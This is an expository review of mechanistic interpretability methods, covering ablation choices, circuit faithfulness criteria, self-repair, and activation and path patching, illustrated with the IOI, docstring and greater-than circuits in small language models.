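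*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats each ablation as a dose of the opposite signal and shows that, with all three standard methods, the data determines the dose, so it differs from prompt to prompt. Even mean ablation is neutral only on average. If a neuron's activation barely differs between a true statement and its false partner, replacing that activation with the overall average can be a very large dose for that pair.

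### Is the circuit needed, and is it enough?

Ablating a circuit tests whether the model needs it to perform a task, while ablating everything else tests whether the circuit can perform the task alone. A study that reports only one of these results leaves the other question unanswered.

A model could have two identical copies of a mechanism, either of which can do the whole task. If a researcher ablates everything except one copy, performance holds up, and that copy looks like the full explanation even though the model uses both. If the researcher ablates only that copy, performance also holds up, and the copy looks irrelevant. Together, the two results show that the copy can do the task and that something else can too.

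Ablating a component can also make it look more relevant to a task than it is. When Wang and colleagues ablated the first MLP in GPT-2 small, the logit difference on IOI changed sign, so the wrong name got the higher logit. But an MLP works on each token position separately, so this one cannot move "Mary" to the end of the sentence by itself. Performance on IOI depends on this MLP, but performance on most other tasks quite possibly does too.

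Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found this problem on a larger scale. They used two automated methods to find circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLPs, which is the usual evidence that a circuit matters. But ablating a different task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much. With one discovery method, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, and with the other method by 5.4 points more. The different tasks' circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but very few of the neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

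The heads that preserve much of a model's accuracy on their own are not always the ones whose removal does the most harm. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting language models to low-resource languages, describes a set of heads in a Llama model that kept much of the model's accuracy when every other head was set to zero. Removing this set did much less harm than removing the circuit the study proposed. Other heads could probably do the same work, or had been interfering.

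### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues generated their IOI sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, and its average probability was 49%.

The team worked backwards from the output. Using path patching, which changes the signal along chosen connections only, they looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes. In the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the proposed roles are:

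| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Look back from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
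| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the regular name movers stop working |

The evidence for these roles is uneven. The team did not have time for some of the checks it wanted to run on the duplicate token and induction heads, including a closer look at their parameters.

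The circuit includes each head only at certain token positions, and makes up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. This figure understates the circuit's size, because the team left every MLP running when testing it. MLPs after the first made little difference when the team ablated them one at a time, but ablating all of them at once lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes which attention heads matter when all the MLPs are available, but not what the MLPs contribute.

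### How the wrong average hid important heads

The IOI team described a mistake it made with mean ablation in its companion post. In early versions of the work, the team averaged each head's output over IOI prompts with the same template, expecting this to remove the information the model needs for the task. The average removed the identity of the repeated name, but it still contained the fact that a name was repeated, because every IOI prompt repeats one.

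Suppose a duplicate token head writes 1 in some direction when the current name has appeared before, and 0 when it hasn't. Its average over IOI prompts is 1, so mean ablation replaces a 1 with a 1. When the researchers ablated the duplicate token and induction heads this way, performance hardly changed. The heads that detect the repeated name looked unimportant because the ablation had left their signal in place.

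The team then switched to reference prompts with three unrelated names, which they called ABC prompts, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name repeats in these prompts, so the imaginary head's average output is 0, and ablation now removes the signal. The researchers still averaged each template separately, because a given position might hold a verb in one template and a name in another, and mixing templates would have disrupted the grammar as well.

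A low score for the duplicate token heads was plausible, so nothing in the output would have revealed the mistake. Recognising that the reference prompts were wrong required understanding what those heads do. The same reasoning applies to the corrected version. ABC prompts also call for a name at the end, so the averages preserve whatever makes the model produce a name. The IOI circuit can therefore score highly without explaining that part of the behaviour.

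### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. They write M for the whole model, C for the circuit, and C∖K for the circuit with a set of heads K also ablated. F(C) is the average logit difference over IOI prompts when ABC averages replace every head outside C.

**Faithfulness** compares the circuit with the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

The whole model scored 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, which is where the 87% comes from.

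The gap is a weak test on its own. The team also scored a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, which had no backup or negative name movers and fewer duplicate token and induction heads. Its gap was 0.1, so it did at least as well as the full circuit with half the heads. One possible reason is that leaving out the negative name movers raises the logit difference, which could make up for the loss of other heads that also raise it.

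**Completeness** compares circuit and model again after the same heads have gone from both. For every subset K of the circuit:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.

This exposes the problem of the two identical copies. Suppose the model scores 4 and the proposed circuit contains only one copy. If K is that copy, the circuit has nothing left and scores about 0, while the model still scores 4 using the other copy. The difference of 4 shows that the circuit is incomplete, although its faithfulness was perfect.

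A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the team tried three ways of choosing K. The differences were small for ten random subsets and for each of the seven classes. The naive circuit did clearly worse on these tests, which is the best evidence that the extra heads belong in the circuit. The team then searched for bad cases by adding heads to K one at a time to make the difference as large as possible. The worst case had a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score.

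After those removals, the circuit and the model no longer behaved alike at all. The sets that caused this mixed heads from several classes (one had two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head), so it was hard to tell from them what the circuit was missing. On this search, the full circuit did no better than the naive one. The IOI circuit therefore fails the definition of completeness, which covers every subset, although a search for the worst case is a harsh test and perhaps no circuit found by hand would pass it.

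**Minimality** is meant to keep passengers out. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit for which removing v as well makes a real difference:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large.

The set K accounts for redundancy, since removing one of two identical copies changes nothing while the other remains. With two other duplicate token heads already ablated, removing the third lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, the largest effect in the circuit. The smallest effect came from two backup heads, whose removal changed the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, even after the team had ablated the name movers and negative name movers.

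All 26 heads had an effect of at least 1% of the model's original score, which the team took as a pass. This threshold is generous, since researchers can choose the K that gives each head the largest effect. Without the same figure for heads outside the circuit, it is hard to tell whether 1% is more than the effect of an arbitrary head.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident, when they ablated all three known name movers at once to check for others they had missed. Name movers normally write the answer, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss. The team labelled eight of these heads as backups, using a cut-off that it called arbitrary. Four behaved much like regular name movers, and the other four were a mixed group. Researchers who relied on ablation alone would have concluded that the model hardly needed its name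 movers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied how common this is on ordinary text. The work had support from MATS. They resample-ablated individual heads in seven models, from Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small up to Llama-7B. For each head they compared two numbers: the change in its direct effect on the logit of the correct next token, and the change in that logit after the rest of the model had responded. They defined self-repair as the gap between them:

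self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The head's importance would be 0.2 by ablation score and 0.5 by direct logit attribution. Rushing and Nanda argue that it isn't clear which is the head's "true" effect.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" (2024) found self-repair, where the rest of the model compensates for an ablated head, for many later-layer heads in all the models it tested. The repair was usually partial and very noisy. The model could compensate almost fully for a head on one token and not at all for the same head on another, and on some tokens it did better without the head.

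Part of the repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's length (the rescaling step known as LayerNorm). Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If S is the divisor before ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no other component reacts, then:

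Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect

For example, a head might contribute 0.5 to a token's logit of 15. If ablating the head shrinks the divisor enough to make S/S′ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. This drop is less than half the head's contribution, even without any backup head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

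The type of ablation also affects how often the rescaling divisor shrinks. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the rescaling fixed.

Another part of the self-repair comes from components that counteracted the ablated head, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. After the ablation they have less to cancel, which offsets part of the loss. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a detailed study of one of the two negative name movers, attributes 39% of the self-repair to the pair when all three name movers are ablated. It describes the backup heads, by contrast, as having no large negative effect in the intact model and starting to contribute only after the ablation.

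Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that any of these components switch on in response to damage. They turned a signal down in steps, rather than deleting it, and measured how each later component's contribution changed. For most of the components they tested, the contribution changed linearly, with no threshold at which a backup switched on. Of the ten IOI heads that their intervention could reach, seven followed this pattern, and all seven were already opposing the signal in the intact model. On this account, the apparent repair occurs because these heads oppose the signal less as it weakens.

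Ahmad and colleagues' main experiments used a different task, judging statements true or false, in four larger models. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect there, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues mostly swapped a signal for its opposite, which need not shorten the residual stream the way removing a head does.

How much self-repair matters for circuits depends on what the researcher wants to know. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires deciding which components belong in it. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair won't hide them. But it could easily lead to mistakes about borderline components, and the near-total repair of the IOI name movers shows that self-repair can hide even the most important heads on a narrow task.

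### Scoring published circuits again

A faithfulness score depends on several choices that researchers could reasonably make differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found no two that used the same ablation method. They then tried several ways of scoring three published circuits: the IOI circuit, a circuit for completing Python docstrings in a small attention-only model, and a circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays in Pythia-2.8B.

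For the IOI circuit, the main changes were these:

| Change from the original method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower (statistically significant only when ablating whole heads) |
| Ablate at every token position instead of following the circuit's positions | Lower |
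| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Test only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than with the names the other way round |
| Work out a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The result for connections fits the original claim least well. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit with specific connections between its heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads, so any two heads in the circuit could still communicate even if the proposed circuit did not connect them. Ablating connections instead tests the circuit as proposed. The median score then rose well above 100%, even though the test is stricter. The proposed circuit therefore favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, which suggests that it leaves out connections that normally weaken this preference. Miller and colleagues thought such a score would have made the IOI team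 considerably less confident and might have led them to a different circuit.

The docstring circuit's score dropped when Miller and colleagues tested it using the token positions that its discoverers had specified but left out of their own test. Important computation therefore probably happens at other positions. When the researchers ablated connections, the circuit also performed far better under mean ablation than under resample ablation.

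On the sports task, the accuracy that indicated failure depended on the type of ablation. The model had to choose between three sports, so mean ablation of the whole model left it guessing, with about 33% accuracy. Resample ablation replaced activations with those from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so the fully ablated model was always wrong. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation. The original study was designed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit, so this result doesn't refute it.

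Miller and colleagues argue that in many cases no single ablation method gives the right score, and they show why with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew in advance. At each position in a string, the model calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces these positions with identical ones, so the connection can be left out of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the positions and makes the model fail, so the connection has to be included.

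An earlier study graded three automated search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods relied on resample ablation or an approximation to it. All three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues instead graded them against the circuit that resample ablation requires and had all three work with connections. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly.

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". Researchers should use zero ablation if they want an IOI circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if they take that decision as given and want to know how the model picks the right name. On this view, the 87% is a correct answer to one fairly specific question. Some choices are still better than others, and Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose specific connections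 or token positions test exactly those.

### Errors that cancel in an average

A circuit can match the model's average score without matching the model on any single prompt. Here are four invented prompts, with the logit difference for the whole model and for a proposed circuit:

| Prompt | Whole model | Circuit | Error | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | +3 | 400% |
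| 3 | 5 | 3 | −2 | 60% |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | +1 | 125% |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 159% |

Dividing one average by the other gives a faithfulness of 100%. But the circuit's mean absolute error is 2 logits, more than half the size of the effect it is supposed to explain. A circuit that returned 3.5 for every prompt would also score 100%, with a mean absolute error of only 1.25. The proposed circuit's output evidently doesn't predict which prompts the model does well on.

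The last column shows why the order of averaging mattered so much to Miller and colleagues' results. Prompt 2 dominates because the model's own logit difference there is small, and dividing by a small number gives a very large percentage. On real IOI prompts, they found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and even the middle half of the scores varied widely. They recommend reporting a circuit's worst-case performance as well as its average.

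Lawrence Chan, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, made a related criticism of the IOI circuit in a later review. Chan thought the circuit was probably overfitted to the average logit difference, because it does much worse on the average absolute error per prompt, E[|model − circuit|]. One of the paper's peer reviewers had raised the same issue.

Chan nevertheless considered the average a sensible measure for this paper. Some of the variation between prompts may be noise, and a researcher who wants to know why the model usually gets IOI right doesn't have to explain all of it. A good average is little help to a researcher who wants to understand the model's failures, because that requires explaining the variation.

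Chan also warned that a high percentage can hide a large loss of ability. Suppose random guessing gives a prediction error of 10 nats, the model achieves 2.1, and the part that researchers can explain achieves 2.6. The explained part recovers 7.4 of the 7.9 nats by which the model improves on guessing, or about 94%. But an error of 2.6 might be typical of a model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size, in which case the missing 6% could contain everything that makes the larger model interesting.

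### How MIB scores circuits

*MIB* deals with the variety of methods by fixing most of the choices in advance. Each prompt comes with a set counterfactual prompt, and the benchmark replaces everything outside the circuit with its activations on that counterfactual. Final scores come from a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data. The basic measure is:

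f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference between the answer to the original prompt and the answer to the counterfactual, N is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Subtracting m(∅) ensures that an empty circuit scores 0. A score of 1 means that the circuit's logit difference equals the model's.

The benchmark is meant to compare methods of finding circuits, so it doesn't judge a method by a single circuit. It scores circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plots f against size. It then calculates two areas:

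- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and it rewards methods that find components that help with the task.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better, and it penalises circuits that do better than the model as well as those that do worse.

Earlier studies had often used "faithfulness" to mean both how well a circuit performs the task and how well it describes the model. The distinction matters for the naive IOI circuit, which leaves out the negative name movers. Leaving them out may help the circuit's performance, but it makes the circuit a worse description of what the model does.

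Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.75 on IOI in GPT-2 small, as expected if they recover nothing with half the model's connections or fewer. The best methods in the original benchmark scored 0.02 or 0.03. Several new methods also reached 0.02 or 0.03 in a shared task later that year (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*), so there is little room for improvement on this model and task. Scores on harder tasks were worse. On the more difficult set of school science questions, the best score for Llama-3.1 8B was 0.18.

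The results also support Miller and colleagues' point about matching methods. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a fast approximation to patching had a CMD of 0.03 when counterfactual activations were used to find circuits, and 0.29 when averages were used. The benchmark's developers expected this because the scoring also uses counterfactual activations. Using the same ablation method throughout makes scores comparable, but it doesn't show that the method suits a given question.

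The two areas have weaknesses of their own. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding components that work against the answer. If the method ranks components by the size of their effect, it adds these components early, which lowers the circuit's score. The areas also give equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, so the small circuits that a person might hope to understand, those with less than 1% of the connections, account for only a hundredth of the range.

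CPR and CMD are both based on ablating everything outside the circuit, so a circuit that misses a redundant copy of a mechanism can still get a perfect score. Some recent studies also report the effect of removing the circuit itself. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports both tests and compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. All 75 circuits beat every random set. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also reports both, but it uses "completeness" for the score that remains after removing the circuit, so 0 is ideal. This is a much easier test than the one Wang and colleagues gave the same name, because it requires removing the whole circuit only once, with no search through its subsets.

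## Activation patching and path patching

Most researchers who studied circuits between 2022 and 2024 used activation patching to find candidate circuits. They copied an activation from one run of the model into another and measured how the output changed.

### One pair of prompts

The method needs two prompts that, as Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching*, differ in one key detail. For IOI they could be:

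- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- Corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. The researcher then runs the model three times.

1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, still counted as Mary minus John. It should now be negative.
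3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with the saved clean output. Let the later layers respond as usual and record the new logit difference.

The effect of the patch is the share of the gap that it closes:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the clean run scores 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run −1.4. The patch has closed 2.1 of the 7 logits between the corrupted and clean runs, so its effect is 0.3. The researcher repeats the patched run for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and averages the effects over many pairs of prompts to find which heads matter.

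An effect of 0.3 means that the head's output depends on which name is repeated, and that the rest of the model uses that information. Heads that handle grammar, or that signal that a name should come next, do the same thing in both runs, so patching them has no effect. Ablation offers less control because it removes everything a component contributes.

### The direction of patching

The procedure above copies clean activations into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising, and it finds activations that are enough to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run is noising, another name for resample ablation, and it finds activations that the model needs in order to keep the behaviour. The two can give very different answers. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, which produces the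 output:

| How C works | Denoise A or B alone | Noise A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
| C needs only one of them | Restores the behaviour | No effect |

Denoising one component at a time misses components that are both necessary, because restoring one leaves the other corrupted. When two components can substitute for each other, noising either one alone misses them because the other still works. The name movers and their backups in the IOI circuit are close to this second case.

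A null result from a denoising patch is hard to interpret. Even if the output doesn't change, the patched component may well have held half of what the model needed. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, instead says that an unchanged output means the relevant information was somewhere else.

Positive results can also mislead, because patching one late component can restore a behaviour completely even when earlier components are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words as necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Patching it restores the behaviour completely because its activation, saved from the clean run, already reflects the head's effect.

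### The question that the corrupted prompt asks

Patching can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. With the same clean IOI sentence, different corrupted prompts ask different things:

| Corrupted prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|
| "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave…" | Which name is the indirect object, and where it stands |
| "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave…" | Which name is the indirect object, with its position unchanged |
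| "When John and Mary went to the store, Alice gave…" | Features particular to IOI, such as the fact that a name repeats |
| "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave…" | Everything that depends on the names |

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much the choice of corruption matters. They denoised every head in GPT-2 small on 500 IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they replaced the two names in the opening clause with unrelated ones, they detected all three name movers, both negative name movers and no other heads, so a study using only this corruption would have missed the S-inhibition heads.

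Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vector of a key token, which saves them from finding a matching word. Zhang and Nanda advise against this when a suitable replacement word exists, because noise can disrupt the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the name mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After noise was added, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' outputs recovered the full logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise.

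The choice between adding noise and swapping words also affected results on other tasks. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, the middle-layer peak for factual recall was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words. On some arithmetic problems in another model, swapping gave the sharper peak, so noise doesn't exaggerate every result.

Measuring effects by probability can also cause a study to miss components. With the second name swapped, the corrupted model gave "Mary" an average probability of 0.03. A head that suppresses "Mary" could lower that probability by at most 0.03, and the cut-off for detection was a drop of about 0.027. One negative name mover scored −0.022, so it was missed. Zhang and Nanda found it easily with the logit difference, which they recommend because it has no such lower limit.

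The logit difference can also mislead. A corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer the higher logit, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that logit and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the two logits separately and computing several metrics, which takes little extra work once the model has run. They also recommend using prompts that differ narrowly when exploring, to learn what each component tracks, and a wide range of prompts when confirming a circuit.

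### Path patching

When a researcher patches a head, every later component can respond, so a head that writes the answer directly can look the same as one that influences another head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in the IOI study to distinguish these cases. They changed the output of a chosen sender and let that change affect only a chosen receiver.

For example, to test whether an S-inhibition head influences where the name movers look, the sender is the S-inhibition head and the receivers are the name movers' queries. The procedure is:

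1. Run an ABC prompt, with three unrelated names, and save the output of every head.
2. Run the matching IOI prompt and save the same outputs.
3. Run the IOI prompt again. Give the sender its ABC output and freeze every other head at its IOI output. Recompute the MLPs and the rescaling steps. Save the queries that the name movers would now compute.
4. Run the IOI prompt one last time, replacing only the name movers' queries with the saved ones. Let everything after them respond normally.

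The measured effect is the change in logit difference between an ordinary IOI run and this last run, averaged over at least 200 pairs of prompts. Freezing the other heads blocks indirect routes through them. If the sender influences the name movers through a head in the next layer, that head keeps its old output, so the sender's change does not reach the name movers through it. The MLPs are not frozen, so a route through an MLP still counts as direct.

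Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit back from the output, starting with the final residual stream as the receiver. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference, and they called these heads the name movers. They then used the name movers' queries as the receivers and found four earlier heads with notable effects, which they called the S-inhibition heads.

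Path patching showed that the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers, but not what information they carry. The team tested two possibilities with ordinary activation patching: the heads might signal which name is repeated (the token) or where it first appeared (the position). It built prompts in which each signal was either right or reversed, with a third option of an unrelated name for the token, and copied the S-inhibition heads' outputs from these into normal runs. The results for all six combinations came close to a simple sum:

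logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Here each signal counts as 1 if right and −1 if reversed, and an unrelated token counts as 0. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. Reversing both signals took the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" then scored above "Mary" by about as much as it had scored below. Claims about what heads do need direct tests like this one, in which the answer changed with the property the researchers thought the heads carried. The test also showed that position mattered more than twice as much as the name itself, contrary to the obvious guess.

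### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, also from Redwood Research, extended the method from single connections to any set of paths from input to output. Consider a model with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add to the residual stream. Giving every path its own copy of the input x turns the model into:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

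When all four copies are the same, this is the original model. Suppose a researcher thinks the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output. If that's right, x₃ is irrelevant, so replacing it with a different text and leaving the other three copies alone won't change the model's output.

Real hypotheses are only roughly right, so the team reports a score:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change under the hypothesis) / (average change if no path matters)

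It takes the absolute size of the change on each example before averaging, which prevents the cancelling errors that flattered the IOI circuit.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. In the standard account, an induction head finds the word to repeat by using what a previous token head wrote in the first layer. The team started with only the paths in this account and added more where the predictions failed:

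| Hypothesis | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
| Induction heads also read what first-layer heads write about the current token | 48.6% |
| The match can involve several recent tokens, not just one | 55.2% |
| One induction head also copies words that tend to recur, whatever came before them | 73.5% |

A hypothesis that scores zero on this scale does no better than one in which the induction heads' inputs don't matter. The standard account was qualitatively right but missed most of what these two heads do on ordinary text. Some of the later improvement is unsurprising, because a hypothesis that allows more paths leaves less of the model to disrupt. But the additions were specific, and one revealed a separate behaviour, which the team called parroting.

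Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that this score, like other sufficiency scores, can be perfect for a hypothesis that leaves out redundant components. They add that a good score on one set of texts does not guarantee a good score on others.

In late 2024, *The Same But Different*, a comparison of models trained in different languages, called path patching the "most standard and widely-accepted technique" in the field. It gives this wide adoption as the method's main advantage, because new results are easier to check against old ones. It also notes that path patching by itself only identifies important heads. Agreement between two path-patching studies is weaker evidence than agreement between two different methods, since both studies may miss the same things.

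### The docstring circuit

In 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak made one of the most thorough independent uses of activation patching, as SERI MATS scholars mentored by Nanda. They studied one of Nanda's toy models, which has four attention layers and no MLPs, and looked for a task it could do but a similar three-layer model could not. They chose completing Python docstrings, which describe a function's arguments. If a function takes the arguments "load", "size" and "files", and its docstring has already described "load" and "size", the model should name "files" next.

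The model got this right about 75% of the time, but it could do so in several ways, such as by counting lines. Heimersheim and Janiak added arguments to the function's definition so that counting would fail and the model would have to find the argument that follows "size". The model was right 56% of the time on this harder version, compared with 17% by chance.

The study used three corruptions and batches of 50 prompts filled with random words. A, B and C are the relevant arguments, and C is the answer.

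- Replacing C in the definition showed where the answer travels. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 copy it from the definition to the end of the prompt. Heimersheim and Janiak named them argument movers.
- Replacing A and B in the definition showed how the model marks C as the argument after B. Head 1.4 carries information about B to the comma that follows it, and head 2.0 carries it on to C. A hardly mattered.
- Replacing A and B in the docstring showed how the model knows which argument it has just described. Head 1.4 brings information about B to the end of the prompt. (The head does a different job here from its job in the definition.)

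The argument movers can then match the B at the end of the prompt with the B recorded at C, and copy C. For each corruption, Heimersheim and Janiak first patched the residual stream at every layer and position to see when information moved, then patched individual heads to see which ones moved it, and then checked the attention patterns. They ran almost everything in both directions, but most of the plots they published show noising.

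The main patching experiments missed two heads that were essential to the proposed mechanism. Head 0.2 records that B follows the word "param", which marks each line of the docstring, but all three corruptions left "param" unchanged. Head 0.4 supplies information about position, which doesn't change when one word replaces another. Heimersheim and Janiak found both heads by looking at attention patterns and running extra tests.

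For the final check, they kept eight heads (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6) and resample-ablated all the others. The circuit was right 42% of the time. They also found that removing heads 0.0 and 2.2 from the full model raised its accuracy from 56% to 72%, so these two heads had been getting in the way. The 42% can be turned into at least three different scores:

| Comparison | Calculation | Score |
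|---|---|---|
| Full model | 42 / 56 | 75% |
| Full model, adjusted for chance | (42 − 17) / (56 − 17) | 64% |
| Model without the two harmful heads, adjusted for chance | (42 − 17) / (72 − 17) | 45% |

All three calculations are correct. The first counts correct guesses toward the circuit's score. The second excludes them, but the harmful heads still lower the standard the circuit is measured against. The third compares the circuit with the best version of the model that the researchers found, which is arguably fairest because both leave out the harmful heads. Heimersheim and Janiak could have led with 75%, but they opened their write-up by saying that the circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance, which is close to the lowest of the three figures.

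Adding head 1.0 raised the circuit's accuracy to 48%, and also adding heads 0.1 and 2.3 raised it to 58%, above the full model's 56%. The eleven heads would therefore seem to explain everything by the first calculation, but they score 75% by the third. Leaving out harmful components may have inflated the naive IOI circuit's score in the same way, and Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

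All the measured rates in this final check are multiples of 2%, which is consistent with a sample of 50 prompts. If the sample was that size, the 42% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the improvement from head 1.0 amounts to three prompts.

The central finding has held up better than any exact percentage. When Zhang and Nanda patched the same model on 200 prompts, they detected heads 3.0 and 3.6 with every combination of metric and corruption they tried. Whether they detected most of the other heads depended on the method. The final check was also fairly coarse, since it let the eight heads act at any position and didn't restrict the connections between them. Miller and colleagues later got a lower score when they restricted the heads to specific positions.

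### The greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) ran a wider range of tests in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, which Hanna and Liu worked on in Redwood's REMIX programme. They gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at the two digits it predicted next. Their metric was the total probability of years after 32 minus that of the rest, and this averaged 81.7% over 10,000 such sentences.

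The corrupted prompts change the starting year's last two digits to 01. Almost any ending is later than 1701, so a component that favours endings above 32 when the starting year is 1732 will now favour lower ones too. This change keeps the sentence natural and isolates the comparison between years, but it leaves out how the model determines that a year should come next.

Working back from the output with path patching, the team found four MLPs, in layers 8 to 11, and seven attention heads. The heads bring the starting year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs raise the probability of later years. Path patching also separated what each MLP does itself from what it does through later ones:

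| MLP | Drop when patching its direct effect | Drop when patching its effect through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 14% | 39% |
| Layer 9 | 28% | 32% |
| Layer 10 | 56% | 16% |

This fits the team's interpretation that the layer 8 MLP mainly prepares information for the others. Ordinary activation patching would have combined the two columns.

Hanna and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's, when inputs were corrupted everywhere except along the circuit's paths. It was −36.6% when inputs were corrupted inside the circuit and normal outside it. The circuit was therefore largely sufficient and necessary on this task. They also tried other circuits of similar size in similar places. Those that cut every route from the year to the output scored very badly, while those that kept a route scored better the more components they shared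 with the proposed circuit.

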